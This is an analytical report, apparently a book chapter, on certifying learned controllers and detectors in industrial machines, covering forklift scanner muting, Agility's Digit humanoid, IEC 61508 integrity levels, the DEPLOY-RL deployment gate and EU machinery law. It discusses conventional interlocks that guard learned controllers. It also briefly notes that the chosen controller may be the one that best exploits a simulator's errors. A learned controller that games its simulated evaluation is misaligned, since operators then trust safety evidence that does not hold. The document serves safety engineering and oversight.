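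The scanner's usual mistake under the original rule was to treat a wall as a hazard, which wasted time. Under the new rule, the network can also mistake an occupied area for an empty one, and the forklift then keeps moving near a person. The software has followed its rule, so its log shows no breach, just as the tank's safety filter logged none when the gauge read low. Engineers can prove that the state machine applies the rule correctly in every state, but the forklift's safety also depends on the network correctly identifying empty areas.

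Even a very good network would make such mistakes across many warehouses. Suppose that people enter the area 200 times a year at each site while a forklift is working in a trailer, and that the system misses one entry in 10,000. Then

200 × 1/10,000 = 0.02 missed entries per site per year

which is one every 50 years. Across 500 sites, it is ten a year. Most would probably not end in an injury, because the worker may notice the forklift or stay out of its way. But staff at any one site would probably see a perfect record for decades, and could become as confident as the operators who had worked beside bypassed guards without an accident.

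The risk may also fall mostly on a few workers, which the average would not show. If the network performs poorly on one posture, such as kneeling, or on one route past stacked pallets, nearly all the misses may involve those who regularly kneel or take that route.

### Whether a planned exception is safer than a bypass

The best argument for muting is that people may switch off a scanner that keeps stopping the forklift. The German surveys found that people bypass protection that slows the work down and often leave it off afterwards, and that many managers know about it. Apfeld and colleagues suggested in 2006 that cameras able to tell human limbs from tools would remove much of the incentive to bypass protection, because they interfere only when someone is in danger.

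On the assumed numbers, muting is worthwhile even if it stops only one of the 500 sites from leaving its scanner off all year. At that one site, people would enter beside an unprotected forklift 200 times, while the system with muting would miss ten entries across all 500 sites. This result depends on the miss rate. If the system missed one entry in 100, it would miss 1,000 a year, and muting would have to stop five sites from leaving their scanners off just to break even.

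It is uncertain how many sites would do that. Only 14.9% of DGUV's respondents said that people frequently or permanently bypass devices such as light barriers, compared with 45.4% for movable guards. But light barriers and similar devices mostly protect fixed machines, and a scanner that stops a forklift in every trailer is a greater nuisance. The surveys don't cover autonomous forklifts, so they make the argument plausible but don't prove it.

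People can also bypass the cameras. If steam or poor light keeps restoring full protection, staff have the same reason to intervene as before, and someone could shrink the restricted zone, much as refinery operators narrowed their optimisers' limits. A changed boundary in a configuration file is harder for an inspector to notice than a key left in a door switch. Apfeld and colleagues noted that their sample might overrepresent visible bypasses compared with those made in software.

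A warehouse has options besides muting the scanner fully or letting it stop the forklift in every trailer. It could fence the loading area and fit a gate with an interlock that restores full protection whenever the gate opens. The forklift could also keep some protection while its scanner is muted, such as a low speed limit and a bumper that stops it on contact. Apfeld and colleagues discuss a similar compromise for machine tools, a special operating mode in which the guard is open but the tool runs slowly and only while the operator actively permits it. A slower forklift would load fewer trailers an hour, but a worker the cameras missed would have more time to get out of the way.

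## A humanoid that cannot simply be switched off: Agility's Digit

Most machine safety relies on machines staying where they are when they lose power, as a forklift does. If something goes wrong, a circuit cuts the power, the brakes close, and the machine needs no software to stay safe. This doesn't work for a robot standing on two legs, because its motors keep it upright with constant small corrections, and it falls when they lose power.

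Digit, a humanoid robot from the Oregon company Agility Robotics, has worked in warehouses and factories long enough to show how engineers deal with a robot that cannot simply be switched off. It mostly lifts and carries totes, the plastic bins that warehouses use for loose goods.

### What happens when the power goes

As a rough model, treat the robot as a weight on top of a stiff pole. If it is leaning by an angle θ₀ when the motors stop, its lean after t seconds is about

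θ = θ₀ · cosh(t / √(h / g))

where h is the height of the weight, g is the acceleration of gravity (9.8 m/s²), and cosh is a function that soon grows exponentially. With the weight 1 m above the floor, a lean of 1° becomes 11° after one second, and the robot hits the floor less than a second later. A real robot's knees may go limp, in which case it folds up sooner.

The newest model, Digit 5, weighs 129 kg and stands about 1.81 m tall, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). If its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 1,000 joules, four times the energy of the same mass rolling at 2 m/s. An emergency stop that cuts the power can therefore create a worse hazard than the movement it ends, because the robot may fall.

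### From a remote button to an onboard safety computer

According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, safety was far from a priority when the team was a small research group, because nobody else used the robots. By the third generation of Digit, the only functional safety feature was a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but if communication failed, the robot fell, which created risks the engineers had not accounted for.

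Conveyors and presses normally cut power when they lose a signal, because the worst result of a false alarm is lost production. If Digit did the same, a dropped radio link could make it fall on someone nearby.

The next version carried its own safety computer, a programmable logic controller that could step in if the main control system had a bug or made a bad decision. It also had a category 1 stop, which keeps power on until the machine has come to rest, whereas a category 0 stop removes power at once. If communication failed, Digit could now come to a controlled stop. Customers' staff also got a handheld pendant they could use to intervene.

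Agility Robotics announced these features in March 2025 and said that the safety computer's functions meet performance level d. heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains this as a chance of dangerous failure between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. The figure applies to safety functions such as registering the emergency button and eventually removing power, but keeping the robot balanced in the meantime also depends on its motors, battery, leg sensors and balancing software.

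A controlled stop therefore works only if much of the robot still works. It does little good if a knee motor seizes, the battery disconnects or a foot slips on a wet patch. Agility's public accounts also leave unclear which software balances the robot when the safety computer overrides the main control system. If the fault is in the balancing software, a stop that relies on it may fail.

Agility concluded that its improvements were "still not enough" to guarantee the safety of people nearby. Every Digit it has deployed works inside a workcell, an enclosure with physical barriers, whenever its motion or stability could endanger employees. A barrier that is strong enough, or further away than the robot can fall, protects people from all of these faults, including unforeseen ones.

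### Which parts are learned

Agility combines conventional robot control with learned policies, which are programs that choose the robot's actions based on what it senses. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, Agility trains these policies on demonstrations by people operating the robot remotely and through reinforcement learning in simulation. It also trains perception models, which the robot needs to locate totes, and runs tens of thousands of simulated scenarios in parallel. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes a learned model that Agility developed using NVIDIA's simulation software to coordinate the robot's whole body.

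The safety computer is a conventional industrial device. The Digits now at work also don't use learned software to decide whether a person is close, because they have no function for detecting people. An error in a learned policy can make the robot drop a tote or stumble, but the barrier still separates it from the staff. On Digit 5, a learned detector will provide some of the protection that the barrier provides now.

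### The record behind the barriers

Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation and nine customer facilities. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) says the company operates in all nine, including sites of the car-parts maker Schaeffler, the logistics company GXO and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), which draws on Agility's prospectus, calls the nine facilities "committed", a term that may cover sites where no robot is working yet.

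The number of robots is small and uncertain. Nexithon Technologies reports that Agility's investor slides list three at GXO and eight at Schaeffler, while Schaeffler has said that three work in its American plants. Toyota's contract covers seven.

At GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, Digit takes totes from mobile robots and puts them on conveyors. It has moved more than 100,000 totes since 2024, and it also stacks them on the floor, according to Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment*. Neither company has published how many hours moving the totes took. At a Schaeffler factory, Digit needs about a minute to carry a basket from a press to a conveyor. If each tote at GXO also took a minute, 100,000 of them would account for about 1,700 hours, a small part of the 65,000 hours. The rest may include other sites, slower tasks and a lot of waiting.

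Agility also claims about 98% accuracy "while on-task" at GXO. If that is the share of totes handled correctly, Digit would mishandle around 2,000 in every 100,000. A dropped tote might cause only a short delay when Digit works behind a barrier, but it could break someone's foot if people worked within reach.

Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* reports that Digit passed a field evaluation at one customer's site, carried out by an independent test laboratory that the American workplace-safety regulator recognises. These evaluations cover mechanical and electrical hazards and interaction with people. Agility says they are site-specific, so the result shows only that this installation met the required standards. Yet Agility also says that passing one proves Digit is ready for real-world applications.

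The 65,000 hours are useful evidence about lifting, walking and wear, but they show very little about how well a robot avoids people, because the barriers kept people away. They are also few compared with the hours Agility plans. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) summarises the company's merger filing, which projects about 7,000 Digit 5 robots by 2030. Agility hopes each can work more than 20 hours a day, so such a fleet would accumulate 65,000 hours in less than half a day. The summary covers sales, prices and planned deployments, but not the number of falls or injuries, or the safety risks that such a filing would normally disclose to investors.

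### What Agility has announced for Digit 5

Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026. The robot is supposed to work without a workcell, sharing a space with people while keeping a safe distance from them, which the company calls cooperative safety. This is a more modest goal than working in contact with people, as some light robotic arms do.

The robot uses new sensors and AI software to detect people. It should then steer around them, stop or sit down, depending on the situation. Lights and sounds warn that it is about to move. Jonathan Hurst, one of Agility's founders, told MoveTheNeedle.news that an independent safety system on the robot can intervene without a connection to the cloud. Losing that connection should therefore not disable the protection.

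Some of this exists outside the announcements. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes the robot dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. A demonstration like this shows that the detector and the legs can work together, but not how often the detector misses someone or whether the robot still gets down safely with a full load on an uneven floor.

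Agility has built about 10 Digit 5 robots, according to Nexithon Technologies. Early customers should get theirs in the first half of 2027, with general availability by the end of that year. Peggy Johnson, the chief executive, had earlier aimed for full commercial availability in early 2027, according to OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus*. GXO's next two sites will start with Digit 4 and switch to Digit 5 later. In June 2026, NVIDIA said that Agility would use its inspection laboratory to prepare the detection system for third-party certification, which the system had not yet received.

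In his *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness* (Shelton, 2026), Agility's chairman, Damion Shelton, told the US Senate that safety often lags behind technical ability and that the industry owes the public a safety argument backed by data. For Digit 5, meeting that standard would mean publishing figures on how often the robot fails to detect a person, fails to stop, or falls, from sites where people walk past it.

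### The floor space a slow stop needs

Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Bloomberg (reprinted in Claims Journal) that a warehouse cannot hold 150 robots if each needs a "10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If he meant feet, each enclosure would cover about 19 m², and 150 would cover about 2,800 m². Removing the walls may save less space than that, because a robot without walls needs enough clear space to reach a safe state before anyone gets to it.

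The separation rule for warehouse robots gives an idea of the amount. For a wheeled robot moving at 1 m/s, the distance came to 0.7 m. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a humanoid at the same speed reacts in 0.1 seconds, needs 2 seconds to stop walking and sit down, and moves another 0.5 m as it does so. A person walking at 1.6 m/s then has to be at least this far away:

1.6 × (0.1 + 2) + 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 = 3.36 + 0.1 + 0.5 ≈ 4 m

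A circle with a radius of 4 m covers 50 m², more than twice the area of the enclosure. This comparison slightly overstates the space the humanoid needs, because its circle moves with it and can overlap with those of other robots. People may also use the space whenever the robot is elsewhere or seated. In a quiet aisle, doing without walls could save a lot of room.

If people in a busy aisle enter the circle 60 times an hour, and the robot spends 20 seconds each time sitting down, waiting and getting up again, it loses 20 minutes of every hour. Staff might then shrink its detection zone, much as workers bypass machine guards.

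Slowing down helps this humanoid much less than it helps a wheeled robot, because the person covers 3.36 m of the 4 m. Halving both the robot's speed and the distance it travels while stopping would save only 0.3 m if sitting down still took 2 seconds.

If engineers count the robot as stopped once it stands still, and that takes half a second and a quarter of a metre, the distance drops to 1.3 m. But a standing robot still depends on its balance, and one that is 1.81 m tall can fall on a person 1.3 m away. Engineers who use the shorter distance therefore need evidence that the robot will not fall in the meantime.

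Blind corners also make it harder to keep people safe, because a robot that needs 4 m to respond safely cannot do so if a person first comes into view 2 m away. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Agility is working with the safety company FORT Robotics on a stop pendant and on systems that extend the robot's awareness beyond its own sensors. A sensor on the far side of a corner could give the robot enough warning. The robot would then depend on a communication link again, so it would need a safe response to losing the signal, such as keeping away from blind corners until the signal returns.

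### Choosing where to stop

Sitting down is not always the right response when Digit is carrying a load. Digit 5 should be able to lift 22.7 kg. If it holds a tote of that weight half a metre in front of its own centre of mass, the combined centre of mass moves forward by about 7 cm, so the robot has to lean back. If it suddenly lets go, it is leaning too far back and has to correct at once. Dropping the tote may also hurt someone, but sitting down with it takes longer and could trap a hand underneath.

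Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, discusses a related case, in which a robot loses its authorisation mid-task. Software can often undo a partly completed transaction, but stopping a physical action halfway can create new risks. Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes withdrawn permission from a fault or a hazard, and points out that an action can be safe but unauthorised. A robot that finishes placing a tote after a supervisor has revoked the job may endanger nobody, but someone with authority should have approved that way of ending the task beforehand.

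A site could write down its approved endings for each stage of the work. A hypothetical version for Digit might begin like this:

| Stage of the task | A person comes too close | Permission withdrawn, nobody near |
|---|---|---|
| Walking with empty hands | Stop and sit | Walk to a parking spot and sit |
| Carrying a tote | Stop, lower the tote while sitting | Put the tote on the nearest marked spot, then sit |
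| Tote half on the conveyor | Hold the tote still and stay standing | Finish placing it, then step back and sit |

The last row is awkward because staying upright keeps the tote from falling but leaves a powered, balancing machine next to a person. A site with different conveyors might choose differently. Existing industrial conventions for machine states may already define some of these endings, and Gill-Lakhowal recommends checking what they cover. The recommended test is to withdraw permission at random moments and compare the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. Staff should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors.

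The need for an active stop also restricts what the robot may do beforehand. It must never enter a position from which it cannot get down safely, such as a long stride across a gap with a heavy tote held high. Its software has to check every movement for collisions and for whether the robot can still get down safely, and the battery has to keep enough charge for it to do so.

### A standard still in draft

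General standards for industrial robots exist, but none yet deals specifically with robots that may fall over without power. A working group of ISO, the international standards body, is writing one, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots with legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced.

In June 2026 ISO's catalogue listed the document as a committee draft at stage 30.20, when committee members begin to comment. Wider consultation and approval normally follow, and the requirements can change at each step. Agility says it contributes to and leads projects in this group and in an American one preparing a related technical report. Its engineers know the failures first-hand, but the company also has a commercial interest in rules its own robot can meet.

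Even if ISO 25785-1 were finished, it would cover only the robot. ISO will develop a second part separately to cover the application, meaning the particular task, the layout, the load and the people nearby. Whether Digit should sit down or put a tote on a conveyor depends largely on these details. A manufacturer could therefore comply with the first part while the customer still had no agreed rules for the aisle where the robot works.

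The scope also excludes homes, places open to the public such as shops, hazards from loads such as molten metal or acid, and robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. Agility collects training demonstrations by remote operation, so a robot could be outside the scope while a person drives it and inside once its own software takes over, although the danger from a fall is the same. The company is also helping to write ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification for AI in safety functions, which is more relevant to the learned detector than to the legs.

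### The lawsuit against Figure

A lawsuit against Figure AI, another American humanoid maker, concerns how seriously a company takes such questions before any standard requires it to. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his allegation that Figure dismissed several of his concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

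Gruendel claims to have warned executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. According to OODA Loop's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower*, Gruendel's lawyers say Figure fired their client in September, days after the most direct and best-documented of these complaints. Particle.news' *Figure AI Faces Whistleblower Lawsuit Alleging Dangerous Robots and Retaliatory Firing* also reports allegations that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch (6 mm) gash in a steel refrigerator door and that, after a major funding round, Figure weakened a safety plan it had shown to prospective investors.

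Figure denies the claims, attributes the dismissal to poor performance and says it will contest the suit. These reports date from soon after the filing, when no court had ruled on either account.

A ruling might not settle whether the robots are dangerous, because a retaliation claim depends mainly on why the company dismissed its employee. The gash suggests a large force, but the harm to a person would also depend on the speed of the blow and the shape of the part that hit them. Figure or an outside laboratory could measure the peak force of the robot's arms against an instrumented dummy and publish the results, which would be useful to anyone planning to work near the robot, whoever wins the case.

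## Certifying a learned safety function: standards, statistics and the EU Machinery Regulation

Agility wants an outside body to certify the people detector on Digit 5, a robot meant to work without barriers. The certifier will have to judge a neural network by methods developed for relays, valves and hand-written software.

### From a hazard to an integrity level

The general standard for functional safety is IEC 61508. Engineers who follow it begin with a hazard analysis. They list what could go wrong, estimate how often the protective function would have to act, and decide how often the company can tolerate the harm. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the relationship for a function that rarely has to act:

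hazard rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

Suppose a tank's ordinary controls would overfill it once every five years, and the owner accepts one overflow every 1,000 years. The interlock may then fail at most 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.5% of the times it is needed.

The standard groups such targets into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the bands for each demand, and the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs also prints hourly ones:

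| Level | Chance of failure on each demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The tank's interlock needs SIL 2. The hourly column applies to functions that must act more than once a year, such as the scanner on a warehouse robot. Digit's current safety computer meets performance level d, which comes from a related standard and has the same hourly band as SIL 2.

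To claim a level, ABB says, the supplier needs evidence of the hardware's architecture, its failure rate, and the quality of its design process. The supplier calculates the failure rate. If a float switch jams once in 100 years on average and technicians test it every year, a jam lasts about six months before they find it. The switch is therefore jammed about 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5% of the time, which just meets the tank's target if nothing else in the interlock fails. If they test it every three years, the figure is 1.5% and the switch drops to SIL 1. The calculation also assumes that the test would reveal a jam, but the rod test at Texas City did not detect the leaking float.

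Design mistakes don't follow a failure rate, so assessors examine how the engineers worked. They check that each safety requirement leads to a specific part of the design, and that someone reviewed and tested that part.

### Why a trained network fits the scheme badly

A switch jams at an unpredictable moment, but the rate across thousands of switches is fairly stable. A neural network that misses a kneeling worker in an image will miss the worker every time it processes that image. How often it fails depends on how often people kneel, so it has no failure rate of its own to compare with the table. The same detector could have a perfect record in one warehouse and fail daily in another where workers kneel to reach low shelves.

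Duplication helps less too, as with the forklift's cameras, because two copies of one network can miss the same worker together.

The evidence on process is also hard to supply. For a requirement such as "detect every person", nobody can completely specify what a person looks like to a camera, so thousands of training images serve as the specification. An assessor can't trace the requirement to particular weights in the network the way they could trace "close the valve at 4 m" to a line of code.

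*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) says that conventional functional-safety standards have not addressed these features of learned software. It adapts AMLAS, an existing framework in which engineers write a safety argument as they choose data, train the network and test it. Under the framework, the argument is meaningful only for a particular system in a particular setting. That suits the example of the kneeling worker, but it makes certificates harder to reuse. A switch with a SIL 2 certificate can go into many tanks, while engineers may have to gather new evidence about a detector for each new type of site.

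### Putting a certified function around the learned one

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469), published in January 2024, gives international guidance on the problem. It distinguishes between using AI inside a safety function, using a conventional safety function to guard equipment that AI controls, and using AI to design safety functions. Because it is a technical report, it describes methods but sets no requirements, so a supplier cannot certify a product against it.

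The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is meant to fill that gap. According to BSI, the British standards body, it keeps the same scope and includes specific details on machine learning. Part 1, "Requirements", became a registered project in May 2024. Part 3, which will contain worked examples, was a committee draft when voting on it closed on 11 April 2026, a stage at which the text can still change.

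Most companies avoid the problem by choosing the second use in TR 5469. They leave the learned controller uncertified and certify a conventional function that limits the damage the controller can do. The interlocks at Yokkaichi, the laser scanner on a mobile robot and the barrier around Digit all follow this pattern.

The learned controller still affects the result, because it influences the demand rate. If a learned controller pushes the tank towards overflowing once every two years instead of once every five, the same interlock gives

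0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025 overflows a year

or one in 400 years. The interlock's certificate is as valid as before, yet the owner has missed the target of one in 1,000. To notice this, somebody has to count how often the interlock acts and compare the count with the rate assumed in the hazard analysis.

Omron adds that the multiplication is valid only if the protective function is sufficiently independent of the controls. A shared level gauge would remove that independence. Running the learned controller and the interlock in one field controller, as Yokogawa's newest system would allow, could also remove it.

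This arrangement doesn't help when the protective function itself has to recognise something, as in NVIDIA's muting system for forklifts. Digit 5 has the same problem if it has to steer around people and ignore pallets.

### How many hours without a failure

If theory can't supply a failure rate, testing might. Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant average rate λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. After n hours without a dangerous failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore

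λ ≤ 3 / n per hour

Showing a failure rate below one per million hours, the upper limit for SIL 2, takes 3 million failure-free hours, or 342 years for one machine running day and night. SIL 1 takes 300,000 hours and SIL 3 takes 30 million.

Agility reports 65,000 hours for Digit. If none of them included a dangerous failure, the bound is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one failure in about 22,000 hours. That is nearly five times the limit even for SIL 1. Four years of continuous operation at Yokkaichi come to about 35,000 hours. If those hours were also free of dangerous failures, the learned controller there could still cause one every 16 months on average. Both records are too short to show that dangerous failures are rare, though they are not evidence that the machines are dangerous. In both cases, other protection made the proof unnecessary.

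A fleet collects hours faster. The 7,000 robots that Agility projects for 2030, at 20 hours a day each, would reach 3 million hours in about three weeks. The roughly ten Digit 5 robots built so far would need 41 years. If a single dangerous failure occurs during that time, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the required total rises to 4.7 million hours. A new version of the network arguably resets the count to zero, since nobody knows whether retraining introduced a new blind spot.

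The hours also have to include the situation being tested, and Digit spent its 65,000 hours behind barriers. For a detector, encounters are a better measure than hours, and the same formula applies with n as the number of encounters. The earlier forklift example assumed that the cameras miss one entry in 10,000. Demonstrating that takes 30,000 staged entries without a miss, which is tedious but possible. If people approach a robot 60 times an hour in a busy aisle, a target of one missed person in a million hours allows one miss in 60 million encounters. Demonstrating that takes 180 million encounters without a miss.

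Staged encounters are also limited to the postures, clothes and lighting that the test team chooses. If the team never kneels, 30,000 successes are no evidence that the safety function works for a kneeling person.

### A statistical gate for learned controllers

In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) propose software that examines a trained controller in simulation and returns one of three verdicts: deploy it, reject it, or abstain and leave the plant to a conventional controller. They tested the method on a simulated paper machine and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant.

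The operator first writes what the paper calls a deployment contract. It specifies the conditions the controller must handle and how likely each is, the largest share of runs that may fail (5%), the accepted chance of a wrong approval (10%), and the fallback controller. The experiments used 70% normal operation and 30% stress. On the paper machine, stress meant sensor noise, delay and sensor drift.

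A run fails if its score falls below 0.8, where

score = 1 − (0.5 × violation rate + 0.3 × tail risk + 0.2 × share of the run spent recovering)

This definition of safety is lenient. A run with a violation rate of 10%, a tail risk of 0.3 and a fifth of its time spent recovering scores 0.82 and passes.

The software then searches for the boundary between conditions in which the controller succeeds and those in which it fails. It concentrates its simulations there, especially on conditions that are likely under the contract. A neural network called the certifier turns the results into a risk estimate p between 0 and 1.

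To find out how far to trust p, Jang and colleagues trained about 500 other controllers, with 18 combinations of settings and 28 random starting points. They ran each in fresh scenarios drawn from the contract and labelled it unsafe if it failed in more than 5% of them. A safe controller gets an error score of 0, and an unsafe one gets 1 − p, which is large if the certifier underestimated the danger. The safety margin q is the 451st smallest of the 500 scores. The rule is:

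- deploy if p + q ≤ 0.05
- refuse if p > 0.05
- abstain otherwise

Suppose 60 of the 500 controllers are unsafe, and the certifier gave 40 of those a p of 0.99 and the other 20 lower values. The sorted list starts with 440 zeros, followed by 40 scores of 0.01, so q is 0.01. The software would deploy a new controller if its p were 0.03, abstain if it were 0.045 and refuse if it were 0.2.

The proof uses conformal prediction, the method used to set a tank gauge's margin from 99 dipstick readings. If the new controller is exchangeable with the 500, its error score is equally likely to fall at any of the 501 positions in the ranking. The score exceeds q in at most 50 of those positions, or just under 10%. If the software deploys an unsafe controller, p is at most 0.05 − q, so the controller's error score, 1 − p, is at least 0.95 + q. This is greater than q, and the score exceeds q at most 10%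 of the time, so the chance that a controller is both unsafe and deployed is at most 10%.

The bound covers all the candidates, not just the approved ones, so it permits an average of ten unsafe deployments per 100 candidates. If the software approved only 50 of those 100, a fifth of the approved controllers could be unsafe. And if fewer than 10% of the candidates were unsafe, approving all of them would satisfy the bound.

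The measured results are better than the bound. Across the two simulated plants, 4.4% of approved controllers were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative, and the software reached a definite verdict for 88.6% of controllers. Part of that advantage comes from comparing methods that abstain at different rates. When Jang and colleagues adjusted all the methods to decide 85% of cases, the share of approved controllers that were unsafe was 4.8% for DEPLOY-RL and 7.2% for the closest competitor, which needed 185 simulations compared with 152 for DEPLOY-RL. The option to abstain is the most important part of the design, since wrong approvals rose to 16.4% without it.

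However, abstaining is not a safe state, because the fallback controller could also fail. The fallback in these experiments used robust model predictive control, which had a failure figure of 11.2% by the same measure, though the fallback's limits were tighter. In a real plant, the fallback would have the advantage of a long record and behaviour that engineers understand.

The guarantee depends above all on the plant meeting the conditions in the contract. When Jang and colleagues shifted the conditions by 10%, wrong approvals rose from 4.4% to 7.2%. A 30% shift raised them to 19.4%, which regular recalibration reduced to 9.2%, but operators need to detect a shift before they can recalibrate for it. The guarantee also depends on the simulator being accurate, so Jang and colleagues recommend checking it against the plant and running the controller in shadow mode first.

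Exchangeability is easy to break in practice. Engineers usually train many controllers and submit for approval the one with the best simulated results, which may be the one that best exploits the simulator's errors. The paper lists such selection among the things that invalidate the proof.

The failure rates are also far higher than functional safety allows. A run on the simulated paper machine lasts eight hours, so a controller that fails in 5% of runs fails about once every 160 hours. SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. The failures differ in kind, since a failed run means poor or off-limit paper, while a dangerous failure means that protection is missing when someone needs it. DEPLOY-RL is therefore useful for deciding which learned optimiser to put behind an interlock. Jang and colleagues present it as an additional gate that does not replace certification in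 regulated sectors.

### What EU law will require from January 2027

European Union law will soon require an outside assessment of a learned safety function. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The regulation was first printed with a date of 14 January.

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves, but for six categories the regulation requires a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state, to take part. Two of the six concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. The notified body can examine a sample of the product, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system or verify each unit. By contrast,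 the manufacturer of an ordinary light curtain may assess it alone if harmonised standards, the official European ones, cover all the relevant requirements and the design follows them.

Third-party assessment of a machine covers only the learned system that performs the safety function. A company that leaves that function to a conventional scanner instead of its learned controller therefore avoids the assessment. The law thus gives companies another reason to use this common workaround.

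It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stopped learning before the machine left the factory. The regulation's preamble excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving" that follows programmed functions. A frozen network no longer learns, but nobody programmed its behaviour. Intertek (2025) argues that such a network evolved during training and that this shows in its operation, so most machine-learning components would need the stricter assessment. Intertek sells certification and benefits from that reading. Still, the preamble justifies the outside assessment partly by such systems' opacity and dependence on data, which also apply to a frozen network. A manufacturer of a people detector would be unwise to plan on an exemption.

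The regulation also requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine, even while it is learning, nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazard. If this works as written, the forklift's design would have to prevent staff from shrinking its restricted zone from a configuration screen. A machine designed to act autonomously must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

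Retraining is harder to classify. The risk assessment must cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees. An unforeseen change is a "substantial modification", and so requires a new assessment, only if it affects safety and makes new guards or certain other protective measures necessary. A customer whose retraining makes a detector slightly worse at recognising kneeling workers might argue that no new guard is needed. The ban on hazardous changes to settings should still apply, but someone would first have to discover that the detector had become worse.

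Two kinds of records should help with that. Machines must be able to log interventions and each version of the safety software, and the log must be kept for five years after the upload. Autonomous machines must also record data on the decisions of software-based safety systems and keep them for one year. The BCOOLER trials had no public record of this type for their edited limits, and the required records will not be public either, since their only purpose is to prove compliance to an authority that gives a reason for asking.

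The Machinery Regulation's general requirements include that losing power must not create a hazard, which is hard to meet for a robot that falls when its power is cut. Where current technology cannot fully meet an objective, the manufacturer has to come as close as possible. The ergonomic principles include "avoiding a machine-determined work rate", which is relevant to the pace of work at warehouse stations, though the regulation sets no numerical limit. Companies that build machines for their own use count as manufacturers, so Amazon would have these duties in Europe even if it never sold its robots.

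### How the machinery rules fit with the AI Act

Until the summer of 2026, a learned safety component was also subject to the full requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body that deals with occupational safety in standards, the change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

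The requirements are supposed to return through the machinery rules. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must add matching requirements to those rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. These will include the AI Act's provisions on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until the machinery rules have their own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

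For about 18 months, then, a notified body may have to assess learned safety functions without detailed legal requirements for the AI inside them. This gap would exist even if the amendment had not moved machinery, because it also postponed the AI Act's own rules for such products to August 2028. EUROGIP notes that the machinery regulation's general safety requirements apply in full in the meantime, and that the actual level of protection will depend on what the Commission writes.

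The gap in standards is wider for humanoids. *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), an automated summary by Le Fil Robotique, reports that a trade guide reviewed five ISO texts relevant to humanoid and legged robots, including ISO 25785-1, and found that none had been published. Compliance with standards is voluntary, so manufacturers can still sell these robots, but they have to prove directly that the robots meet the law.

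### Duties of makers, integrators and users

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main standard for industrial robots with a stable base. Part 1 covers the robot's manufacturer, and Part 2 covers the integrator, the company that builds the robot into a working installation. The revision states the functional-safety requirements more explicitly and incorporates the earlier guidance on robots that share a space with people. It treats such sharing as a property of the application, not of the robot. For example, an arm that can safely touch people becomes dangerous if the integrator fits it with a knife.

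The American standard for industrial mobile robots, ANSI/A3 R15.08, follows the same division and adds a Part 3 for the companies that use the robots. Their duties matter because sites change after the integrator leaves. If staff move a rack or load the robots more heavily, the original safety distances may no longer be enough. Someone on site has to reassess the risk, keep the protective devices working and train new staff. Much of the harm in the earlier cases began at this stage, with clamped limits, postponed repairs and keys left in door switches, which a certificate issued before delivery cannot prevent.

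### Whether certification keeps safer machines out

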